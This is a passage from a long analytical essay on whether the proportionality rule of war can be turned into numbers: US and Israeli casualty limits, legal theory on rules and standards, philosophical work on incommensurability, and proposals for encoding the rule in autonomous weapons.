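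Some numbers are plainly wrong, so even this much disagreement among experts doesn't make every number arbitrary. Suppose everyone agrees that twelve deaths are excessive for a mortar worth one unit. Then r must be below 12. If everyone also agrees that ten deaths are not excessive for a headquarters worth five units, r must be at least 2. Each agreed case narrows the range a little, but the experiments suggest that agreement runs out while the range is still wide.

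Courts could clarify what "excessive" means by deciding more cases and explaining their reasoning, but so far they have left military lawyers few useful precedents. The *Galić* judges' remark about the football match was hypothetical. The appeal judges in *Prlić* reversed the finding on the Mostar bridge without comparing the harm with the advantage, and those in *Gotovina* left open whether the shelling of Martić's apartment was disproportionate.

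Training might help more in practice. The foreword to Gisel's account of the 2016 meeting in Quebec justifies clarifying the rule on the grounds that armies have to follow the law and that people suffer less when they do. Officers who work through the same examples can learn to estimate casualties better, notice harms they would have missed and recognise the clear cases. They would probably also come to set more similar limits. But two armies could each train their officers to agree among themselves and still set very different limits. Agreement within one army would make its decisions more predictable, but it wouldn't show that its limit was right.

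*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by some of the researchers behind *Unreliable Protection*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests using virtue ethics, which judges conduct by asking how a person of good character would act. For an army, this could mean choosing and training commanders who are honest about what they know, take civilian deaths seriously and will accept some risk to spare civilians. This sounds like good advice for a military academy, but it is less help to a court, because two honest and humane commanders could still disagree about the twelve people above the garage, and the judges would have to decide whether either had broken the law.

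If the disagreement is about values, more surveys will not reveal the correct exchange rate. States could still agree on a rate by treaty, as they have with other partly arbitrary limits. They would then have to defend the number as their own choice, since they could not claim that experts had discovered it.

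## What happens when armed forces set numerical limits on civilian deaths?

Some armed forces have set their own numerical limits on civilian deaths, although no treaty does so. After 2001, the US military began telling commanders how many civilians they could expect a strike to kill before they had to ask a superior. It calls this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. Adams (2017), an American major, describes it as the maximum number of possible casualties "within a decision maker's authority". Israeli officers have worked under similar limits in Gaza.

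Formally, an NCV is a trigger for review, so whoever decides on a strike must still ask whether the expected harm is excessive. The dispute is about whether officers still ask this when they know the strike is under the limit.

### Forecasting the deaths

A commander can apply a limit only if someone has forecast the deaths. US planners watch the area and estimate how many people are inside the expected blast radius, as an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) explains. In simplified form, the calculation is

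expected deaths = people per square kilometre × area destroyed × share still there × share of those killed

Forecasts of civilian deaths depend heavily on their inputs, as one Israeli strike shows. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, gives enough figures for a rough forecast. The UN had registered 110,000 refugees on 1.4 square kilometres, or about 79,000 per square kilometre, and the bombs wrecked at least 2,500 square metres. If nobody had left and people were evenly spread, about 196 would have been in that area. Assuming two-thirds of them would die, the forecast is 131 deaths. If half the residents had already gone south, as Israel had told them to, the forecast falls to about 65. The monitoring group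 Airwars counted at least 126 civilian deaths.

When forecast civilian deaths exceed the limit, the commander must ask someone more senior for approval. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, that person could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president.

The forecasts have had little testing. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had relied on old census figures. He also said the US military never compared expected deaths with actual ones, because in 2015 it had stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes. A Pentagon spokesman said measuring how well one estimation tool worked was generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, saying the military needed such statistics because predicted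 and actual harm differed.

A limit on expected civilian deaths, even a limit of zero, can fail if the forecast is wrong. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul, Iraq. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the military's investigator concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

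### American limits from 2001 to 2018

Peter Gersten, a retired US air force officer, traces the limits to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that an armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into his car with four people nearby. A military lawyer in Florida said the four were civilians and forbade the strike. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. As Gersten remembers it, a general could then say that the limit was six and only four people were present, and the lawyers would have to stand down.

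Numerical limits probably came before the term "NCV", and the accounts that date the limits to 2011 are probably dating the term. Defense Daily reports that the first limits were set soon after the failure to kill Omar and that the term had emerged by 2011. The earlier date depends heavily on Gersten's memory, which is imperfect, since he describes people using the term years before it seems to have existed. The current US instruction on estimating collateral damage is classified, so outsiders cannot use it to settle the matter.

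Several figures have become public. A US report on a strike at Hatra in Iraq found that the attack had broken the limit for the campaign against Islamic State. The report gave that limit as "NCV = 0", according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. The other figures below come from Defense Daily.

| Setting | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
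| Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| Most targets during much of the Obama presidency | 0 |
| The strike at Hatra | 0 |
| Islamic State targets for which Gersten sought higher approval, 2015–16 | 14 or 15 |

The value of the target explains only some of this variation. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article, the limits differed by region for political reasons. Lattimer reports that allies fighting in the same wars had different limits, with Britain and some other European countries tolerating fewer civilian deaths than the United States. This supports reading the limits as policy rather than as statements of what the law calls excessive, since otherwise the same strike could be lawful for one ally and unlawful for another.

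The limits also did not always lead to much scrutiny. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do as he saw best. Perhaps Gersten asked only when he had a very good case. But if a superior always agrees and hands the judgement back, consulting him adds little except delay, unless having to call him discourages weak requests.

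The Pentagon dropped NCVs from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found them "effective or useful", without saying how it had tested this. Lattimer also mentions worries that a ceiling on deaths obscured the duty to avoid or minimise any civilian harm, and that it could work as a licence to kill.

Yet some of the people most concerned about civilians regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought commanders needed an NCV or something like it to force a conversation about civilian deaths. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, thought the numbers made distant commanders think about the people on the ground. He said he might have worried less about losing the numbers if he had trusted the air force to learn from its mistakes.

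### Israeli limits in Gaza

The most detailed account of Israeli practice is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a *New York Times* investigation by Kingsley and six other reporters (2024). They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and checked the military orders with officers who knew their contents.

They found that Israeli protocols had four levels of permitted risk: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians. Sometimes they could risk five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas led an attack that killed up to 1,200 people in Israel, the military leadership made 20 the standard. Mid-ranking officers could now risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even against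 the lowest-ranking fighters. Within that limit, they needed senior approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site, such as a school.

Senior commanders could still approve strikes above the limit, and on a few occasions they approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians. Three officers told the *Times* that the attack on Biari in Jabalia was one of these.

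On the evening of 8 October, the leadership also capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger each day at 500. If every strike had endangered the 20 civilians allowed, the army would have reached the cap after 25 strikes. Officials described the cap as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the *Times* that officers might read it as a quota they had to fill. The leadership removed the cap two days later. The limit of 20 per strike remained, but it did not limit the total because the army could carry out any number of strikes.

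The rules later tightened. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in an attack on a low-ranking militant, unless he was an immediate danger to Israeli infantry. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders.

But a lower limit helps only if the forecast of civilian deaths is accurate. Israeli officers often relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. They assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house near Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were there. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. If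 80% of the neighbourhood had left (an assumed figure), the model would have predicted about three people in the house (16 × 0.2), and under a limit of five the strike would not have gone to a superior.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the *Times* that it had changed its rules after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods. It called the conflict unprecedented and pointed to the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and Hamas fighters' efforts to hide among civilians. It did not answer questions about the forecasting model.

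*+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, had already published similar figures in April 2024. In the text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, two sources said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative marked by an AI system called Lavender, and that it had previously permitted none for such targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the military rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

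More testimony appeared in 2026. The documentary *NAZA*, which consists largely of anonymous interviews with 24 intelligence officers and soldiers, takes its title from Israeli military shorthand for collateral damage. Norris (2026), in *“NAZA” is a raw, real look at life in Tel Aviv*, explains that officers attach a "naza" number to a strike to show how many civilians it will kill. *Haaretz* published a further investigation on 12 October, which found that officers could carry out strikes expected to harm 20 civilians without senior approval, according to *From “Naza” to the Bombing Rooms* (2026), a summary by the Palestinian Information Center, a partisan outlet. That matches the *Times* figure. A veteran quoted in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) spoke of authorising the potential killing of 300 civilians.

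These accounts are not all independent. Yuval Abraham wrote the *+972* investigation and co-directed *NAZA*. The witnesses are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether some appear in both. The *Times* investigation therefore supports the limit of 20 better than the film does.

Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film mistakes part of the targeting process for the whole. He calls the damage estimates "inputs into operational decisions, not the decisions themselves". This caution is reasonable for intelligence officers who supplied a number and did not see what a commander did with it. It applies less to the *Times*, whose witnesses included people who had helped to vet, approve or carry out strikes.

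### One limit and two targets

The limit of 20 applied to a wide range of targets, and an example shows the difficulty with that. Suppose an army sets a limit of 10. One officer wants to bomb a house containing a mortar that has nearly run out of shells, and he expects the strike to kill 8 civilians. Another wants to bomb rocket launchers that will fire in 15 minutes on a battalion crossing a river, and she expects the strike to kill 14.

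Suppose the mortar is worth one unit of military advantage, the launchers are worth 20, and the right exchange rate is two civilian deaths per unit. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has established such values.

| | Mortar | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 8 | 14 |
| Military advantage | 1 | 20 |
| Most deaths that are not excessive | 2 | 40 |
| Is the strike excessive? | Yes | No |
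| Who decides under a limit of ten? | The officer | Headquarters |

The limit is too lax for the mortar, because an officer can approve an excessive strike without senior review. It is too strict for the launchers, because if headquarters takes half an hour to answer, the battalion will come under fire while the officer waits for permission to make a lawful strike.

No single number can fix both problems. The limit would have to be below eight to send the decision about the mortar to headquarters, but at least 14 to leave the decision about the launchers to the officer on the spot.

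An army could set different limits for different targets, as the United States did with a limit of 30 civilian deaths for bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. This would help, but as with a fixed exchange rate, someone would have to rank the targets in advance, even though their value changes during a battle. If officers also treated each limit as permission to cause that many civilian deaths, the limits would in effect become exchange rates for every kind of target, and nobody would have had to defend those rates openly.

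David Deptula, a retired US general, told Defense Daily that the zero limit had backfired against Islamic State by slowing the campaign and giving the group more time to commit atrocities. He was right that the law does not require zero expected deaths, and delay can also kill civilians. But if a superior can waive the limit, it does not rule out any strike, and the harm from delay depends on how long the superior takes to decide. Gersten recalled that answers came quickly when time was short, but that discussions otherwise lasted hours.

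### Do officers treat the limit as permission?

Geoffrey Corn, who had been Gotovina's expert witness, and Charles Wald, a retired US general, replied to the *Times* investigation with *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, published in The Cipher Brief. They say that critics misunderstand the purpose of these limits, and argue that a limit reserves the riskiest decisions for commanders with more experience and a wider view of the battle. They add that a strike under the limit may still be disproportionate and that one over it may be lawful.

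This is a correct account of the law, and the mortar and the launchers illustrate both halves of it. Corn and Wald point out that raising a limit does not mean every strike will kill the maximum number. They complain that the *Times* left out the many proposed attacks that commanders cancelled, but they don't say how many there were either. Their confidence in Israeli practice comes partly from a visit during which the Israeli military briefed them.

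Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, also rejects the charge that using an NCV is a war crime, because the Rome Statute requires proof of a particular state of mind. This argument addresses criminal guilt, but an army could still apply a lawful procedure in a way that led its officers to stop thinking about proportionality.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, fears that this is happening. She describes the NCV as a threshold for "acceptable" civilian casualties, the reading Corn disputes. But she quotes one of *+972*'s witnesses, who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed even if the strike killed 20 civilians. In practice, he said, "the principle of proportionality did not exist". If he was right about his own unit, its officers were using the limit as permission, whatever it was meant to do.

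Gersten's story about Mullah Omar, in which the lawyer overruled General Wald, also complicates Corn's account. Gersten says the Americans wanted a number partly so that lawyers would stop objecting. He added that the commander would then be free to make his own proportionality judgement, so he did not think the number replaced it. But the number would have stopped lawyers from challenging that judgement.

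Critics also suspect that such limits cause anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked volunteers what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave much higher answers than those who saw 10.

Anchoring is different from obeying a permissive rule. An officer who thinks 18 deaths are too many, but approves the strike because the rules allow it, has not been anchored, and better training on the law might correct him. But if 18 deaths seem modest to him because the limit is 20, the limit has probably anchored his judgment, and he may believe he has already applied the law.

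Dorsey says that a casualty forecast may anchor a commander's judgement and that an NCV carries the same risk. This is plausible, since anchoring is well known in other settings, but she cites no experiment in which officers judged strikes under different limits. Schmitt's remark about a quota was likewise a warning about what officers might do.

The evidence from wars is hard to interpret. Woods told Defense Daily that there was "strong evidence" that lower limits led to less civilian harm, but he gave no figures. In October 2023, Airwars recorded 136 strikes in Gaza that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding about a decade earlier. The rise followed the new limit of 20, but Israel had also widened its list of targets, made warning shots optional and begun dropping far more bombs, so harm would probably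 have risen even if no officer's judgement had changed.

Researchers could test for anchoring fairly cheaply by repeating the survey experiments described in the previous section, which asked officers how many civilian deaths they would accept. They would tell half the officers that the limit was five and the other half that it was 20, and stress to both groups that the limit determined only who had to approve the strike. If the second group accepted more deaths for the same target, the number would have influenced their judgement.

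Military records could show whether review by senior commanders changed which strikes went ahead. When Israel halved its limit for low-ranking militants in November 2023, strikes forecast to kill 11 to 20 civilians began to need special permission. If senior commanders then refused most of them, that would suggest junior officers had been approving strikes their superiors considered excessive. If they approved nearly all of them, as Austin did with Gersten's requests, the lower limit would have added a step but changed few decisions, except where officers stopped asking for permission.

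## Can a standard be turned into a number without changing what it requires?

An officer who treats a casualty limit as permission has replaced a judgment with a number, even if the army did not intend it. Legal theorists have studied this kind of replacement for decades, mostly with examples from outside war, such as speed limits. They distinguish a rule, which fixes its content in advance ("drive under 90"), from a standard, which leaves the content to judgment in each case ("drive reasonably"). The proportionality rule is a standard in this sense, despite its name. Strictly following a number in its place will sometimes lead to a different decision from the one the standard requires, so an army or a court has to ask whether that difference is worth accepting.

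### When it pays to decide in advance

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers work out most of what the law requires once, before anyone acts. Standards typically cost more to interpret and apply, because each person has to work out what the law requires before acting, and a court may do it again afterwards.

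Whether a detailed rule saves time depends on how many decisions it covers. In an invented example, a rule takes 1,000 hours longer to write than a standard but saves two hours per decision, so it makes up the extra time after 500 decisions. An army at war might make that many decisions in weeks. But if it needs a separate rule for each of 50 kinds of target, and each kind comes up only 100 times, each rule takes 1,000 extra hours to write and saves only 200.

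Kaplow also expects people to comply better when they can easily find out what the law requires. A driver can read a road sign, but a commander who has to guess what a court will later call excessive may guess too high or too low.

In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when lawmakers supply the detail. The 200-metre standard was precise, but the judges announced it sixteen years after the shelling, so it gave the gunners no notice. An army can give notice without a number, for example by publishing worked cases that its lawyers agree on. Some of the benefits people expect from numbers therefore come from settling the details in advance.

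### Rules that cover too much or too little

A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits plenty of reckless adults. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) calls such a rule over-inclusive because it excludes people it need not, and under-inclusive because it admits people it was meant to exclude. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule is also both, since it excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. DeCew, in a review of the book where Schauer develops the theory, notes that Schauer does not regard such rules as defective, since they are generalisations and generalisations have exceptions.

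Whether a ban on dogs is a rule depends on how people respond to exceptions. A waiter who admits a guide dog because it will not bother anyone is treating the ban as a rule of thumb. If he turns the dog away simply because it is a dog, he is treating the ban as what Schauer calls an entrenched generalisation, and only then is it a rule in Schauer's sense.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to put a number on proportionality. If officers ignore the number whenever they disagree with it, the standard still requires what it did before, but their decisions will be nearly as inconsistent as they were. If they obey the number even when it seems wrong, their decisions become more consistent, but some of them will be consistently wrong. Schauer thinks there are positions in between. An officer could look for the best decision in each case while counting the value of a shared rule as one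 of her reasons. She might then obey a limit she thinks is slightly too low, but not if obeying it would mean losing a battalion.

Whether a strict number does better than judgment depends largely on whether the targets differ more than the officers do. Suppose that, of the three officers in the earlier discussion of expert disagreement, B always sets the right limit, A sets a fifth of B's limit and C sets four times B's limit. Suppose also that there are three equally common kinds of target, and that a strike is equally likely to have any expected death toll from one to ten. The table shows the share of strikes that the officers would wrongly approve or refuse under a fixed limit of five and under their own limits.

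| Right limits for the three kinds of target | Wrong under a fixed limit of five | Wrong under the officers' own limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 8 deaths | 20% | 29% |
| 1, 5 and 20 deaths | 30% | 21% |

The crude number makes fewer mistakes than the officers when the targets are fairly similar, even though one of the officers is never wrong. The officers do better when the targets vary more. The example counts every mistake equally and assumes that somebody knows the right limits, though people dispute what those limits are. But it shows that a number can be wrong in many cases and still improve on the officers' judgment.

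### Deciding "in the dark"

A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. He used the term "open texture" for the way general words have both clear and doubtful cases.

Better drafting cannot remove the problem, because lawmakers do not know what cases will arise and so have not decided what they want in all of them. The councillors chose quiet over cars but never considered whether they would also choose it over a child's toy. If they insist that "vehicle" always means the same thing, they settle such questions "in advance, but also in the dark". According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart thought open texture an advantage, because it lets people interpret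 a rule reasonably in situations lawmakers did not foresee.

A limit of ten civilian deaths still has to be interpreted, even though nobody doubts that eleven is more than ten. Someone has to decide whether a teenager carrying ammunition counts as a civilian, and whether the limit includes patients who will die when the power fails. The number also doesn't help with cases that nobody imagined when choosing it, which might include an attack on rocket launchers about to fire on a battalion.

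Hart also explains why strict rules work well in some parts of the law. Lawmakers can ban killing and add a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because hardly anything else about a killing changes our view of it. They cannot do the same for carelessness, because how much care a person should take depends on the danger and on how burdensome the precautions would be. The law therefore sets a general standard of reasonable care.

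The ban on aiming at civilians resembles the ban on killing, and the law of war states it as a strict rule. Proportionality is much more like reasonable care, because it starts from the idea that a military advantage can sometimes justify civilian deaths.

Hart describes a compromise in which a legislature demands "fair" prices and lets an agency set figures for each industry after an inquiry. A headquarters that sets casualty limits for a particular campaign does something similar. But such an inquiry would normally hear arguments from both sides, and the families who live near the targets have no chance to argue their case to the headquarters.

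### Comparing things that have no common unit

Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so philosophers often call them incommensurable, but they can still be compared. For example, destroying a village to kill one sentry is clearly excessive. Some people wrongly infer incomparability from incommensurability, and the philosopher Ruth Chang, who edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), has done much to separate the two ideas.

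The middle cases are harder. Suppose an officer cannot say whether ten expected deaths are too many for an attack on a certain headquarters. She is probably just as unsure about nine or eleven. If ten deaths exactly balanced the advantage of the attack, nine should seem clearly acceptable and eleven clearly excessive. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used this kind of test to argue that sometimes neither of two options is better and they are not equal either. He called such options incommensurable, using the word more strictly than Chang does.

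Chang thinks that even these options are comparable. She starts with the village and the sentry and reduces the harm by one casualty at a time. She argues that no single small step could turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so the middle cases must be comparable. She calls the options in those cases "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Some critics reply that the middle cases are merely vague.

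For someone choosing an exchange rate, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because there is no single correct figure in the middle on any of these views.

### Why 200 metres and not 201?

Vagueness is a separate problem, because it arises even when everything is measured in the same unit. In *Persistent Questions*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart notes that a man with a shining scalp is clearly bald and one with a thick mop of hair is not, but people could argue forever about whether a man with only a fringe is bald. No single hair makes the difference, just as no single metre separates a near miss from a suspicious crater and no single death makes an attack excessive.

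Zając (2023), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, thinks exact answers to such questions look absurd. If someone said it was acceptable to make seven families homeless, but not eight, to save one life, he would take this as "a marker of insanity".

But lawmakers draw lines like this all the time, usually without objection. Some lines are pure conventions. A country can drive on either side of the road, as long as everyone uses the same one. A speed limit is less arbitrary. Road safety determines a range, and the exact value within it is a convention, so 88 or 92 would do about as well as 90, but 300 would not.

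A casualty limit, like a speed limit, has to be picked from a range of plausible figures, but the range is much wider. Zając discusses how many lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Notre-Dame cathedral, and thinks that one and ten are both plausible answers but a thousand is clearly too many. A legislator who picks one figure from a range that wide has made a serious moral choice, and cannot excuse it by saying that every line is arbitrary. Asking why the 200-metre standard was not 201 metres is therefore a weak objection, but asking why it was not 400 is a much better one, because that change would have excused most of the stray shells in Knin.

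### What would the numbers count?

Before comparing two totals, someone has to decide what goes into each. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), argues that only some benefits count. A war may end a recession or speed up scientific research, but those benefits cannot help to justify killing. The benefits that count are those in the war's just aims, such as resisting aggression. For a particular attack, Hurka also counts some savings in the attacker's own casualties and costs. He sees no similar limit on the harms, so damage to the economy counts against a war even though a boost would not count in its favour.

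Hurka is less sure about harm that depends on somebody else's wrongdoing. If people volunteer to stand around an arms depot as human shields, he finds several defensible answers to whether the attacker should count their deaths in full, and he leaves the question open. Depending on the answer, he thinks the economic sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War may have been entirely unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate. Two people could therefore agree on the death toll and the exchange rate and still reach opposite verdicts.

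Hurka says that the civilian deaths a war causes should be compared with the number of further deaths it would prevent, which nobody can count because it depends on what would have happened without the war. In 2001 many people made the wrong comparison, hoping that the war in Afghanistan would kill fewer civilians than the 3,000 people who had died on September 11. The war could not prevent those deaths because they had already happened.

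Hurka's account also differs from the law in a way that rules out a single exchange rate. He thinks military advantage matters only because of what it helps to achieve, so the same advantage may justify more civilian deaths in a war against a genocidal enemy than in one over the Falklands. On this view, an army without a just cause could never meet the moral test. The law applies the same test to both sides, and Hurka thinks it probably should, since both usually believe their cause is just. But if he is right about the morality, even a number that matched the law perfectly would often be morally wrong.

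Hurka says there is obviously no precise formula, "such as that 2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours", but he does say that an army should weigh its own soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at a rough rate of one to one. In his view, an attack that kills 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers may be acceptable, but one that kills significantly more civilians than it saves soldiers is wrong.

Even a rate this rough can settle some cases. Zając applies it to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men and fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and child. On Hurka's view, two civilian deaths might be acceptable to save two soldiers, but firing would not have been permissible if the building had contained two mothers with two children each.

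Hurka's argument for a rate of one to one is not very convincing. He thinks an army may favour its own people, but also that soldiers have accepted a risk of death and civilians have not. Since he cannot see that either consideration outweighs the other, he treats them as about equal. Raz's test shows that this does not follow, because if one to one is neither clearly too strict nor clearly too lax, the same could be true of two to one. Hurka's reasons support a range of rates around one to one, which may be all he meant by "roughly".

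### Does every decision already imply an exchange rate?

Leaving a standard vague tends to favour whoever applies it. Under the proportionality rule, that is usually a commander, who wants the attack to succeed and cares about his own troops. Zając expects commanders to use all the discretion a vague rule gives them.

A number reduces the room for judgment. Schauer compares a police officer who must ticket everyone driving over 55 miles per hour with one ordered to "ensure safe driving". The first only measures speeds, while the second also decides what speed is too fast. If an army sets a number, the power to decide moves from its officers to whoever chose the number. That can make decisions easier to challenge, provided the number is public. A classified limit may make officers more consistent, but outsiders can't criticise a limit they haven't seen.

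People who favour numbers sometimes claim that commanders already have exchange rates. They argue that an officer trades lives for military advantage whenever she approves a strike that will probably kill civilians, so she might as well state her rate openly.

This is partly right. Like the agreed cases, each of her verdicts sets an upper or lower limit on her rate but doesn't determine it. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, imagines a commander who believes that an objective justifies 10 civilian deaths but not 100. His limit for that objective could be anywhere from 10 to 99.

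More decisions might narrow the range, but there may be no precise rate to find. The commander may have no settled view about 45 deaths, and if he had to decide, his answer might change from one week to the next. Even a consistent officer need not have a single rate. She might accept five deaths for a target worth one unit and fifteen for a target worth five, which is five deaths per unit in the first case and three in the second.

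Real decisions are even harder to interpret. Chapa recounts that in 1998 President Clinton removed a tannery that Osama bin Laden owned from a list of targets, because he saw little point in killing bystanders without doing bin Laden significant harm. This looks like a judgment about proportionality, but to get a number from it, someone would have to put a value on damaging bin Laden's finances. In other cases, an officer might refuse a strike because a safer weapon is available, and then we can't infer anything about her exchange rate from the refusal.

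A weaker claim, that proportionality decisions should be consistent with each other, is more useful. Suppose an officer accepts twelve expected deaths to destroy a mortar, then rejects eight as excessive for a target she agrees is more valuable. If nothing else is different, she has made a mistake somewhere, and she can see this without assigning units to either target. An army could check its past decisions for such contradictions without publishing an exchange rate between deaths and military value. Even a perfectly consistent rate would only describe how someone decides, which does not make it the right one. The same caution applies to the exchange rates that researchers have inferred from the choices of language models.

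### Numbers that leave room for judgment

An army could set two thresholds instead of a single fixed number, and leave the cases between them to judgment. For a given kind of target, it could say that two expected deaths are normally acceptable and that more than 40 are normally excessive. This fits the way people argue about proportionality. Zając notes that writers usually rely on paradigm cases at either end of a large grey area.

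Wright, the military lawyer mentioned earlier, made a related proposal to sort both the expected harm and the advantage into marginal, moderate and substantial bands. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage would be clearly excessive, and the reverse would be clearly proportionate. If the two ratings matched, he would treat the strike as proportionate but advise against it when fighting insurgents.

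Zając objects that officers would now argue about what "moderate" means instead of what "excessive" means. That is true, but the bands could still help, because officers might agree more often about whether a target is marginal than about whether an attack is excessive. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions.

Someone also has to decide how to treat attacks that fall between the two thresholds. Zając reports that the attacker generally gets the benefit of the doubt under the law. Adil Haque, a philosopher and lawyer whom Zając quotes, argues that soldiers should hold back unless an attack is clearly proportionate. With thresholds of two and 40 civilian deaths, the legal rule would usually allow a strike expected to kill 20, and Haque's would forbid it. Choosing between these rules could affect more lives than moving either threshold by several deaths.

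The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, since there is no special reason to pick 40 over 41. This matters less if crossing the line only changes how strong a justification the officer needs. Schauer describes two kinds of presumption that work this way. An epistemic presumption sets what people should assume when they lack information. For example, a court might presume that a shell landing close to a barracks was aimed at it, unless evidence shows otherwise. A justificatory presumption requires unusually strong reasons for doing something, even when nobody disputes the facts.

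An army could adopt a presumption against any strike expected to kill more than, say, ten civilians. An officer could still go ahead if she had a compelling reason, such as saving a battalion from rockets. This test would be slightly stricter than the treaty's, because a strike whose advantage only just justified twelve deaths would no longer pass. But it would be much less rigid than a ban on all strikes above that number.

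The presumption would have little effect if superiors approved every request to go above ten, as General Austin did with Gersten's, and it would become a fixed ceiling if they approved none.

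## Can a machine be given proportionality as a calculation?

Programmers can write the proportionality rule as a calculation, but only after someone has decided how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. The designs that engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed differ mainly in who makes that decision and when.

Zając divides the rule into three tasks: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive. In the notation used earlier, where an attack is excessive if H > r × A, the first two tasks supply H and A, and the third sets r. The tasks can be done by different people, so a machine might do one of them well and have no part in the others.

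### Writing the rule into software

In 2009 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a component that would check each attack before the robot fired and block any that broke the laws of war. For proportionality, Arkin suggested a five-by-four table, a finer version of the bands that Wright later proposed. The people who fill in the table do the weighing beforehand, and the robot looks up the answer. Zając objects to the table for the same reason he objects to Wright's bands. Arkin also considered letting robots learn from human judgments, but Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly solved cases.

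A more detailed design appeared in 2022. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, started from the cycle that commanders follow when they plan an attack: set goals, analyse targets, compare weapons, assign them, attack, and assess the results. They then wrote the legal tests for each stage as formulas. Three of these concern civilian harm:

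- If two targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians less.
- Treat an attack as lawful only if its expected harm divided by its military advantage is no more than a threshold, p.
- Among the available ways to attack, choose the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

The second formula is an exchange rate, since H/A ≤ p is the same test as H ≤ r × A. Kwik and colleagues do not say what p should be or who should set it. To get H and A, they would have people score possible outcomes by how well each serves values such as civilian life and military advantage, then train a machine-learning model to predict the scores of new outcomes.

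Kwik and colleagues point out that investigators could see which legal tests an attack had passed, because ordinary logic would apply the tests even if neural networks produced the scores. This is useful, but it leaves hidden how the networks arrive at the scores, which is the most disputed part. An investigator could see that the system had divided a harm of 6 by an advantage of 3, but not why it had scored the advantage at only 3.

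Dividing the scores also assumes that zero on each scale means no harm or no advantage. Suppose annotators give attack X a 6 for harm and a 3 for advantage, and attack Y an 8 and a 5. The ratios of harm to advantage are 2 and 1.6, so Y looks better. If the annotators had made the same judgments but started their advantage scale five points higher, the ratios would be 0.75 and 0.8, and X would look better.

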